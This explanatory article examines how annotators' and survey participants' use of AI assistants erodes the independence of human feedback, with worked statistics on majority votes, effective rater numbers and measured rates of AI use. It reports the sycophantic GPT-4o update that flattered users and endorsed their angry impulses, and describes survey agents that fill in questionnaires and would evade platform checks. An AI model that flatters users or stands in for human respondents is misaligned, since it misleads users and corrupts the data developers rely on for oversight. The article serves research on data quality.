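# Human feedback that is no longer independent because people use AI

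## What makes human feedback independent, and how AI use removes it

Human feedback consists of the labels, ratings, comparisons and written answers that people supply so that developers can train and test AI systems. It matters most for assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are built on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text. These collections contain both good and bad answers, with little to indicate which ones users would find correct, helpful or safe, so developers pay people for that information. People who label, rate or write the data are called annotators, and those who find the work through an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk are called crowd workers.

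Developers assume that human feedback comes from people and not from the models. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) was published before ChatGPT existed, when annotators had few tools that could do the job for them. ChatGPT now has more than 900 million users (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*), presumably including many annotators. If they answer with an assistant's help, or answer differently because they use one, part of what developers buy as human judgement originally came from a model.

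### Where human data enters an AI system

People contribute to several stages of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence for ChatGPT. Engineers take a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

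This stage needs far more ratings than people could give by hand, so developers commonly train a second model to stand in for the raters. Annotators see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Their choices are preference data. The second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* from which one can predict the choices. In the usual design, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

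1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

which is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's score pulls ahead. Nothing in this fitting separates good reasons for a preference from bad ones. If annotators lean towards long answers, or towards whatever a particular assistant would have picked, such answers score higher and the assistant in training drifts in their direction.

The work is piecemeal. In Project Lily, the OpenAI programme named in the title of Cox's article, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. Each one summarises what the user was trying to do and rates several versions of the reply from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Nieman Lab describes an annotator on the platform Outlier who works in half-hour blocks, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour, and checks replies against a rubric. For a cover letter, she makes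 sure it uses the experience named in the job description, makes grammatical sense and has the right tone. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (attempts to provoke bad behaviour), according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

Ordinary users also provide feedback, often without thinking of it as data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the training material for the same model. Chats may also be used for training, according to the summary, when users submit feedback through the thumbs and feedback buttons. People provide simpler labels for narrower purposes, such as marking a comment as toxic or harmless, or picking the right option in a multiple-choice question. Developers train on these labels or hold them back as an answer key.

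Human judgement is also used to test models. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small group of users and looks at their thumbs up and down, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. Its own experts also spend time talking to the model. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs to the reward signals for an update of GPT-4o, and the updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The user trials had looked good, and although some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, OpenAI launched it on April 25. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the thumbs were one of several changes that may together have made the model more sycophantic. Users' approval had been used both to train the model and to test it, and a test can't expose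 a fault in training if the test data have the same fault.

### Errors, accuracy and the named model

A person's label is independent of a model, in the sense used here, if the person's errors on a given item do not depend on the model's. A competent person and a competent model will agree on most items because both are right, and this agreement is harmless. A shared error is a mistake that appears in both the label and the model's output because one came from the other.

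Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, give the idea a formal shape. Each question has a true answer Y. An annotator who thinks carefully arrives at a judgement X, her best guess at Y. She can also get a cheap answer Z with hardly any effort, for example from a language model. The assumption is that

P(X, Z | Y) = P(X | Y) × P(Z | Y).

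The formula means that, among questions with the same true answer, knowing the model's answer does not help predict the careful judgement. X and Z are related only through the true answer. But the formula treats all questions alike, and real questions differ in difficulty. A trick question can mislead a person and a model separately. The definition used here therefore holds the question fixed as well as the true answer, and only agreement beyond what the question's difficulty explains counts as dependence.

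Feedback can be accurate without being independent. Suppose a developer wants to test whether a model knows the year the Suez Canal opened, and pays an annotator to write the answer key. The annotator asks the same model and submits its answer, 1869. The label is correct, but it can't be used to check the model. If the model had answered 1859, the year digging began, the annotator would have submitted that instead, and the developer would have marked the model right. A colleague who answers from memory and gets one date in five wrong is less accurate, but her answers are better evidence about the model because her mistakes don't depend on its answers.

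Human feedback is independent only relative to a particular model. A label that an annotator copied from one company's assistant is useless for checking that assistant, but might still be of some use for checking another company's, depending on how often the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The correlation was substantially higher for models that are individually accurate, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. Part of this overlap may come from the questions, because the measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to the truth and more likely to mislead any good model. Even so, a developer rarely knows which assistant an annotator used, and the popular assistants are the accurate ones, whose errors are more correlated.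 *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same problem when models judge other models, where shared errors make a consensus look stronger than it is.

For many tasks, no outside fact determines the right answer. When annotators rank replies by personal preference, Y stands for what the relevant people think, and Zhang and colleagues are mainly concerned with such tasks. A rating copied from the assistant may be sensible and well within the range of human opinion, but it still reflects the assistant's judgment instead of the human judgment the developer asked for.

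### Copying, anchoring and influence

AI use can remove independence in three ways, which differ in how much of a trace they leave.

Copying means submitting a model's answer as one's own, with or without light editing. It is the easiest to detect, though not always easy. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found several contractors on OpenAI projects who had lost their work for copying. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. Reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast completion. They are not allowed to use automatic AI detectors, which an internal document calls unreliable.

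All these signs except speed require written text, which a click on "reply B is better" doesn't provide. Zhang and colleagues make this point about detection software, which looks for statistical patterns in writing and so can't analyse a multiple-choice label. Annotators may also copy only some of their labels. In Zhang and colleagues' model, an annotator reports her honest judgement with some probability *p* and otherwise reports noise or the AI model's answer, so one person's file can contain both careful and copied labels.

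Anchoring leaves less evidence. The annotator looks at the item and decides for herself, but she has already seen a suggestion, and her answer moves towards it. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Often the developer supplies the suggestion, because correcting a machine's draft is quicker than starting from nothing. The practice can also improve the data. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Ashktorab and others (2021) in which AI-assisted labelling in batches raised both accuracy and speed. They also cite Campero and others (2022), who found that people rely too much on AI suggestions even when these are wrong. Both findings can hold, because suggestions that are usually right raise average accuracy, while the errors that remain are disproportionately the model's own.

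Anchoring also falls outside the simplest formal model of cheating, in which each answer is either honest or worthless. An anchored answer blends X and Z on the same item. Zhang and colleagues regard such blending as complex and impractical, and often closer to malice than to laziness. That seems right for someone who sets out to game a payment scheme, but it is a poor description of a conscientious annotator who finds the draft on her screen fairly convincing. Zhang and colleagues' method needs much stronger assumptions to cover every kind of blend, and their own data suggest that those assumptions do not hold in practice.

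Influence is a change in a person's views, style or standards that comes from using an assistant and persists when the assistant is absent. An influenced annotator can work without an internet connection, follow every instruction and report exactly what she thinks. Her answer is an unaided judgement, meaning she had no AI help on that item, but it may still not be independent. In the notation above, copying hides X without changing it, whereas influence changes X itself, so the equation no longer holds even for honest work. Bans and screen recordings cannot reveal influence, because the annotator does not use AI during the task.

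The GPT-4o episode comes close to showing influence but does not establish it. OpenAI observed that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, which shows what people reward in the moment. OpenAI did not report whether users who had spent weeks with an agreeable assistant later judged other answers by a different standard. Influence also makes the right answer harder to define. If Y is what people think, and an assistant has changed what they think, an influenced rating may accurately report current opinion but give the developer no independent view of the assistant that helped form that opinion.

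### Assisted people and survey agents

So far a person has always been present. A survey agent is a program driven by a language model that completes a whole questionnaire in place of a person, and debate about AI in online research often runs it together with assisted answering. The political scientist Sean Westwood argued in 2025 that language models are a potential existential threat to online survey research. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he conflates distinct phenomena, and they separate them as follows:

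- *LLM-assisted responding*: human respondents use a language model to help with their answers, typically on open-ended questions.
- *Simple agentic survey completion*: a person gives an agent the link to a survey and the agent fills it in.
- *Ecosystem-embedded autonomous agentic survey completion*: agents complete surveys inside a managed panel, a standing pool of registered respondents, without human involvement.

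They object that Westwood demonstrated simple completion but drew conclusions about the autonomous kind. An autonomous agent would also have to build up a credible account history and escape the checks that platforms run on devices and on behaviour across many surveys. The reply is a short polemic and does not measure how well those checks work. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected it in May 2026, and its authors then published it themselves. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised the company. Their confidence in the platforms therefore deserves some caution, but their classification does not depend on it.

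These kinds of AI use damage the data in different ways. When a respondent takes help with one open question, her age, her country and her other answers remain her own, and a researcher can discard the doubtful answer. When she gives the survey link to an AI, the account still belongs to a real person, but the data contain none of her judgement. An autonomous agent could supply a fictitious respondent as well as fictitious answers, and one operator could run many agents, so the researcher would also be wrong about how many people took part. Most of the available evidence on feedback for training assistants concerns people who take help.

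### When AI help does no harm

AI help is not wrong in itself. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) estimated that about a third of the summaries they bought from Prolific workers came from language models, but they warn readers "not to conflate LLM use with cheating". The summaries that looked synthetic kept more of the original text's essential keywords (40% against 31%), and would have been good enough for a publisher who needed decent abstracts.

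The same texts would have been of little use to the task's original designers, who wanted to know how people summarise. The synthetic summaries were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of homogeneity against 27% for the human ones. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that anyone commissioning such work ask whether the data are meant to represent human behaviour, preferences or opinions, and if so, whether their diversity matters. They expect AI use to do the most harm when both answers are yes. Both would usually be yes for preference data for an assistant, but might be no for a model answer to a chemistry exercise, provided that someone checks the chemistry.

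Developers openly train on machine-written text. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra lists synthetic data alongside human-generated text, and Anthropic declares synthetic data for Claude Opus 5. When developers know that a model wrote a text, they can keep it out of the reference answers used to judge that model, but they have no reason to exclude model-written text that is submitted as human work.

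Independent feedback is hard to define by listing which tools people may use. Veselovsky and colleagues ask whether text written with a spellchecker counts as synthetic, and the rules that Cox obtained forbid reviewers from using even Grammarly and AI translation. Correcting a comma can't let a model influence which of two replies a reviewer prefers, but AI translation can if the reviewer reads the replies in translation.

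## What shared errors do to agreement, majority votes and measured accuracy

A common safeguard against bad labels is to collect several for each item and take the majority. The reasoning goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 about voters choosing between two answers. If each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as more people vote and approaches certainty. AI use breaks that independence, even if annotators never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who vote in secret still err together if they share a cause of error, such as misleading evidence. An assistant that several annotators consult in private is such a cause.

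### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, five annotators answer yes-or-no questions that are all equally hard. Unaided, each annotator is right 80% of the time. A model is right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. On each question, each annotator copies the model's answer with probability 0.35, regardless of what the others do, and otherwise answers alone. Voting theorists have long studied the same arrangement with an "opinion leader" in place of the model. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) cites an early version by Boland, Proschan and Tong from 1989.

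A single label is now right with probability

0.35 × 0.85 + 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.8175,

or about 82%. A developer who spot-checks individual labels would see an improvement, because the annotators are borrowing from something slightly more accurate than they are.

The other results depend on whether the model has the item right. If it does, an annotator is right when she copies the model or answers correctly alone, so her chance of being right is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.87. If the model is wrong, she is right only when she works alone and answers correctly, so her chance falls to 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52.

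Copying the model's answers raises agreement between annotators. Two unaided annotators give the same answer with probability 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. With copying, they agree with probability 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77 on items the model gets right and 0.52² + 0.48² ≈ 0.50 on items it gets wrong, which averages to 0.73 across all items. Anyone who uses agreement to measure quality would conclude that the data had improved.

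The majority label gets worse. If five annotators are each right with probability p, independently, at least three of them are right with probability

M(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Unaided, this gives M(0.80) = 0.942. With copying, the formula applies separately to the items the model gets right and those it gets wrong, because within each group the annotators are independent again. The majority is right with probability M(0.87) = 0.982 in the first group and M(0.52) = 0.537 in the second. Overall that makes

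0.85 × 0.982 + 0.15 × 0.537 ≈ 0.915.

The majority's accuracy drops only from 94% to 92%, but almost all the added errors are on items that the model gets wrong. The majority is wrong on 46% of those items when people copy the model, up from 6% when they work unaided. The share of the majority's mistakes that coincide with a mistake by the model rises from 15% to 82%.

The table shows the same calculation for other rates of copying. The last column is the share of items on which the model matches the majority label, which a developer would report as its accuracy. The model's true accuracy is 85% in every row.

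| Copying rate | Single label correct | Two annotators agree | Majority correct | Model's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 68.0% | 94.2% | 80.9% |
| 10% | 80.5% | 68.9% | 94.2% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 81.0% | 70.2% | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| 35% | 81.8% | 73.3% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| 100% | 85.0% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% |

A little copying hardly affects the majority label, because individual labels become more accurate, which offsets the lost independence. But even a little copying raises the model's measured accuracy. With unaided labels, that figure is too low, because the majority is sometimes wrong when the model is right. At a copying rate somewhere between 10% and 20%, the increase from copying cancels this error, and the measured accuracy happens to be correct.

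Copying can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model is right 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the first model's. Against unaided majority labels, the second model scores 90% and the first 81%. Against the labels with 35% copying, the second scores 87% and the first 90%, so the worse model ranks higher. Even a flawless model would score only 92% against those labels. Experiments that showed annotators a model's suggestions have measured this kind of inflation.

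The same arithmetic applies to anchoring and influence if 0.35 is the chance that the model's answer determines the annotator's, however that happens. A constant rate is a simplification, because annotators probably rely on an assistant more when an item is hard or tedious. If they do, the damage depends on how often the model is wrong on those items.

### The effective number of annotators

Statisticians express the loss of independence as a smaller number of annotators. The average error of n independent annotators varies from item to item with variance v/n, where v is the variance of one annotator's error. If the errors of every pair have correlation r, the variance of the average rises to (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). A smaller, independent group would show the same variance if its size were

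n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the effective number of annotators.

In the example, two annotators' errors are linked only when both copy, which happens with probability 0.35² = 0.1225. Their covariance is 0.1225 × 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.0156. Dividing by the variance of a single label, 0.8175 × 0.1825 ≈ 0.149, gives r ≈ 0.105. Karge derives the general formula and shows that r equals the square of the copying rate when the leader and the voters are equally accurate. The five annotators are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.105) ≈ 3.5 independent ones. The accuracy of the majority vote is consistent with this, since three independent annotators with 82% accuracy would reach 91%, about the same as the five who copy.

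Hiring more people helps less and less, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is between nine and ten here. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, the vote share in a committee of a thousand is no steadier than it would be among about ten independent voters.

The effective number describes how much the vote share fluctuates, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. Groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in majority accuracy, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes in its review of earlier theorems. In a very large group, majority accuracy depends on whether the shared cause makes individual voters less than 50% likely to be right on some items. If it does, *Odds Law* proves that the majority's error rate approaches the share of such items, rather than zero, as more people vote.

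The worked example is just on the safe side of this line. On items the model gets wrong, each annotator is still right 52% of the time, so a majority vote would eventually outvote the error, but only with a very large panel. A panel of 101 annotators who copy at this rate produces a correct majority label about 95% of the time, barely better than five who work alone. If the copying rate rises from 35% to 40%, the 52% falls to 48%, and adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those items. A huge panel would then reproduce the model's answer on every item, so the model would score 100% against labels that are right 85% of the time.

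Karge's general condition, for any number of answer options, is that copying must stay below D / (1 + D), where D is the margin by which unaided voters favour the right answer over any wrong one. Here D is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the tipping point is 37.5%. No developer will know these quantities precisely for real annotators, but the tipping point matters to anyone who plans to improve reliability by adding labels.

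Real judges can share errors without copying from each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine language models from seven families. The models labelled three sets of 1,000 items, judging, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer. The nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. On the main set, their majority was right 72% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if they had erred independently, even after a rough allowance for some items being harder than others. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

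Annotators who copy from several different assistants may therefore regain little independence. Kohli tried standard methods that weight judges by their estimated reliability, including one with access to the right answers, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Some of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may share more or fewer errors.

Human panels did better in the same study, but panels of ten still counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing labels at random from the 100, so copying can't explain the shortfall. It must come from the items, some of which mislead or divide nearly everyone. A raw effective number therefore reflects both item difficulty and shared error. Measuring how AI use has affected a group of annotators would require comparing their number with that of unaided people on the same items.

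### When people and the model learn from each other

So far the model's answers have been fixed. In practice, developers retrain their models on new human data, and people go on using the retrained models. Let m(t) be the model's position on some question in round t, and h(t) the average position of its users. Each moves part of the way towards the other:

m(t+1) = m(t) + a × (h(t) − m(t))
h(t+1) = h(t) + b × (m(t) − h(t)).

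The fraction a measures how strongly the developer trains on human data, and b how strongly users follow the model. Subtracting one line from the other shows that their disagreement shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b each round. With a and b strictly between 0 and 1, it vanishes. Meanwhile the sum b × m + a × h never changes, so both sides must settle at

(b × m(0) + a × h(0)) / (a + b).

The formula does not include the true value. Suppose the right value is 50, users start at 60 and the model at 80, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. After ten rounds the gap has shrunk from 20 points to about a tenth of a point, and both sides settle at 65. A developer who tracks the gap sees the disagreement disappear, although the users are now further from the right value and only the model is closer to it.

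Steady outside evidence changes the outcome. Let users also move a fraction c of the way towards the right value each round, for example because they check facts or see how things turn out:

h(t+1) = h(t) + b × (m(t) − h(t)) + c × (50 − h(t)).

Now both sides can settle only at 50. They get there eventually with any positive c, but it can take many rounds. The remaining error takes about 46 rounds to halve with c = 0.02, compared with about five with c = 0.2. If the evidence is biased, for instance because users check answers with the same assistant, both sides settle on the biased value instead.

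With a single user, the model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces to the recursion without outside evidence. The full model has many people, who listen to each other and to an AI that averages their beliefs. Each person receives one piece of private evidence at the start and none afterwards. Their beliefs converge, but the common belief can differ from the plain average of the initial evidence, because the network and the AI give some people's first impressions too much weight. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, essentially no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across the range of social networks they consider, but if the AI updates slowly, some weighting does. They liken the problem to model collapse, the decline in quality when models are trained on machine-generated text.

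### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which fresh evidence does not protect against these problems. It defines lock-in as a belief becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or disappear. Qiu, He and colleagues hypothesise that the loop between language models and their users will eventually lead a population to lock in false beliefs.

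Their formal model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users who do not talk to each other. In every round, each user takes a new measurement of an unknown quantity. The measurements are noisy but right on average. Each user combines her measurements with the adviser's stated belief, and the adviser combines the stated beliefs of all users. Users mistakenly treat the adviser as an independent source, although its belief already contains theirs. They therefore count their own evidence twice. The adviser's belief then incorporates this doubled confidence, and the next round doubles it again.

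The result depends on the weight λ₁ that the adviser gives each user's belief and the weight λ₂ that each user gives the adviser's belief, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. Every belief converges to the truth if (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is at most 1, but the probability of reaching the truth is zero if the product is above 1. In simulations, all 15 runs with a product of 0.9 approached the right value, and all 15 with a product of 1.1 settled on a wrong one. Above the threshold, new evidence keeps arriving but carries less and less weight, because confidence from a user's own measurements grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the confidence that circulates between users and adviser grows exponentially. In the recursion above, c would then shrink towards zero, so chance errors in the first few measurements would decide the final belief.

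Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because, with 100 users, it requires only weights above 0.1. Whether it is weak depends on how the weights change as the group grows, and they concede in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. If the adviser divides a total weight of 1 among its users, the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires users to trust the adviser more than themselves. Some people may well do that on some subjects, but it is a much stronger assumption. The model also leaves out factors that work against lock-in. Qiu and colleagues name human fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people.

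They then simulated the loop in natural language. A hundred agents, all run on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. In each round they consulted an "authority", run on the same model, which summarised their opinions back to them. On all four topics the opinions became less diverse and gathered near one end of the scale. However, the agents received no new evidence and followed instructions about how far to trust the authority. The result shows that copies of a language model converge under these conditions, but people may not.

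The third part of the work uses WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in these conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. Their main analysis covers concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They reasoned that if the loop reduces diversity, diversity should fall over time, with a downward turn when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

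The results are mixed. On the main measure, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes that could be examined. This finding held up fairly well under other measures of diversity for two of the changes, but mostly lost statistical significance for the third. When the most active 1% of users were followed individually, all six measures declined after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

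Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence, say that they are not certain why the drops occur, and call for randomised trials. A narrower range of concepts in people's messages need not mean that their beliefs have narrowed, let alone become false. A new version may attract different tasks or lead users to phrase requests differently. Testing the effect on human feedback would require people's unaided judgements before and after long use of an assistant, which WildChat does not contain. Qiu and colleagues compare their feedback loop to an older one, the echo chambers that recommender systems may create, and note that systematic reviews of that literature have reached no definite conclusion.

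### Why held-out ratings cannot reveal the fault

Preference data have the same weakness as labels, but there is usually no right answer to check them against. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works out how a shared shift in ratings affects training. The paper is about raters under psychological strain, not raters who use AI, and it offers a hypothesis without measurements. But its arithmetic applies to anything that shifts many raters in the same direction.

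Suppose a fraction f of the ratings come from affected raters, who are more likely by d to prefer a certain kind of reply. The overall preference for such replies then rises by f × d. With f = 0.20 and d = 0.15, that is three percentage points. Collecting more ratings does not reduce this shift, because the same fraction of them would come from affected raters. Correlation between raters also widens the margin of error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to about 48 independent raters.

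Training can magnify a three-point shift in preference. A reward model that fits a preference of 53% instead of 50% scores the favoured reply 0.12 higher than the other reply. Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength k for moving away from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, a score advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(0.12/k). With k = 0.1, an illustrative value, the odds more than triple. Real training stops short of this optimum, so the actual effect has to be measured.

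The usual check on a reward model is to set some human ratings aside, train on the rest and count how often the model predicts the held-out choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this check cannot reveal the fault if the held-out ratings come from the same affected raters.

Testing on held-out ratings can even favour a reward model that has learned the annotators' shared error. Suppose each pair of replies contains a plain one and one with the polish typical of a popular assistant. Unaffected annotators would choose the plain reply 55% of the time. After long use of the assistant, the annotators who supply both the training ratings and the held-out ratings choose the plain reply 45% of the time. A reward model that always scores the plain reply higher predicts 45% of the held-out choices, and one that always scores the polished reply higher predicts 55%, so the developer keeps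 the second. More held-out ratings, whether from these annotators or from new recruits who use the same assistant, would only make the developer more certain of that choice.

Statistical tests can find some copying in the labels, but a high held-out score is no evidence that the raters were independent. To detect a shared shift, a developer needs a comparison from outside the affected group, such as items with verifiable answers or ratings from people whose judgement the assistant has not influenced.

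## Measurements of AI use among crowd workers and survey participants

In the worked example above, a copying rate of 10% left the majority label as accurate as before, while a rate of 35% ranked the worse of two models first. How often people use AI determines which case real data resemble. Estimates of AI use published since 2023 for crowd workers and survey participants range from under 1% to 84%.

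The estimates come from different platforms and tasks, and researchers variously counted texts that read like a model's, people who admit to using a model, and survey agents. None of these studies sampled the contractors who compare replies for AI developers, so the figures are only indirect evidence about preference data. They also cover only copying and delegation, so someone whom an assistant only anchored or influenced would usually count as unaided.

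### Summaries bought in 2023

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarize abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in about 100 words. They chose the task because it is hard work for people and easy for a language model. Ribeiro and West had also used a version of it in an experiment published in 2019, which supplied summaries written before ChatGPT existed. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers wrote 48 summaries, and 46 remained after duplicates were removed.

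To find the synthetic summaries, the team trained a detector on 144 human texts from the earlier experiment and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions the workers received. The detector classified 99% of held-out texts correctly, and 97% when the abstracts were also absent from the training data. GPTZero, a general-purpose commercial detector, had identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

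The detector rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely synthetic than human, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be synthetic. The headline result of "33–46%" is the range between these two thresholds. The statistical uncertainty is wider, with 95% confidence intervals of 20–45% for the 98% threshold and 31–61% for the lower one.

The team also recorded keystrokes. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but often it was a passage from the abstract. The detector classified all five summaries written without pasting as human. This is limited evidence of its accuracy, because a detector that wrongly flagged 45% of human texts would still classify all five correctly about one time in twenty. The 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract provide better evidence. Workers had pasted these from somewhere else, and the detector flagged ten of them.

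Four to six weeks later the group repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific. This is Study 1 of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, so although the paper appeared in 2025, its estimate of about a third describes the summer of 2023. Counting the summaries with a probability above 50% gave 33.3%. Averaging the probabilities gave 35.2%, and correcting the count for the detector's known errors gave 35.4%. The confidence intervals together span 26% to 43%. (The findings on homogeneity and keywords described earlier come from a larger second experiment in the same paper, on ways to prevent AI use.)

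Pasting again served as a check on the detector, which had no access to the keystroke records. The detector flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had pasted text and 9% of the others, which is good evidence that it was detecting AI use. The 9% could be false alarms or summaries from workers who retyped a model's text.

Both studies measured how often workers copy from AI when copying is easy, the task makes AI help unusually tempting, and nobody has told them to avoid it.

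### From flagged answers to a rate of use

The share of answers that a detector flags is not the share that came from AI, because detectors miss some synthetic answers and flag some human ones. Let s be the true share of AI answers. The detector flags a fraction t of them (the true-positive rate) and a fraction f of the human answers (the false-positive rate). The flagged share is then

s × t + (1 − s) × f,

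and solving for s gives

s = (flagged share − f) / (t − f).

The detector flagged 33.3% of texts on Prolific. If it catches 98% of synthetic texts (t) and wrongly flags 1% of human ones (f), the true share of synthetic texts is s = (33.3 − 1) / (98 − 1), which is also 33.3% because the misses and false alarms cancel out. The accuracy of this correction depends on t and f, which researchers usually measure on texts they made themselves. Workers may edit what they copy, and if that reduces the detection rate to 70%, the same 33.3% implies a true share of 47%.

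The false-positive rate can also change over time. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT came out. If people write more like a model even when they aren't using one, a detector trained on older human texts will wrongly flag more of their writing. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the true share in the example falls to 26%. A text detector therefore can't fully distinguish text copied from a model from text written by people whose style has been influenced by models, and the two problems call for different remedies.

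False positives distort estimates of AI use most when it is rare. If a test flags 3% of answers, a false-positive rate of 1% implies that about 2% came from AI, and a rate of 3% implies that none did.

### What participants admit

When Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed research participants for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% reported using language models to help answer open-ended questions. The sample was about 800 people on Prolific, according to Zulkey (2024) in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. The researchers promised them that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. Many used the platform heavily, and 40% had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours.

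The 34% is close to the estimate for summaries, but it is a share of people rather than of texts. About a quarter of the sample said they sometimes used AI for help with writing, and fewer than a tenth used it very frequently. If the first group used it for one open answer in ten and the second for half of theirs, only about 7% of all open answers would involve AI. A researcher who wants to know how much of her data is affected needs the share of answers that involve AI, which the survey does not provide.

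The most common reason people gave for using AI was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many also said they used it when instructions were unclear. Someone who wants help wording an opinion she already has may still be supplying her own judgement. Xu worries more about people who borrow a model's account of what others think. Newer members of Prolific were more likely to report AI use, as were participants who were male, Black, Republican or college-educated. If the same pattern holds among annotators, AI use would remove some groups' judgements from the data more than others'.

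Workers' own reports can understate or overstate AI use. In the prevention experiment on Prolific, strict behavioural signs identified 31 workers as AI users, but only 11 of them said they were. Other workers may say they used AI because they are clicking at random. In a 2025 survey on Mechanical Turk, 39% of participants said they had used AI for the survey. None of the 150 Prolific participants in the same project said so, although the researchers had flagged five of them.

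### Typing records from 2025

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran a five-minute survey on drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with both open and multiple-choice questions. It flagged participants who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from outside it, who pasted text as often as there were open questions, or who admitted to using AI. It flagged 8% of the participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

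The samples were small, with 50 people in the first group and 49 in the second, so the 8% is four people. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of the participants came from closely related internet addresses. A few people may have run many of those accounts, in which case the 83.7% is weak evidence of how a typical worker there behaves. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who used AI, so they could not estimate t and f. Their rules would miss someone who photographed a question and retyped the answer, and would wrongly flag someone who drafts every answer in a word processor.

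A larger study from the same months found nearly the same rate on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers they could not have typed themselves, judging by a manual comparison of the keystrokes with the finished text, even though the studies had measures in place to deter AI use. Keystrokes cannot show where pasted text came from, and the paper refers to "AI assistance or other forms of outsourced responding". The flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, which suggests that some people were working on others' behalf.

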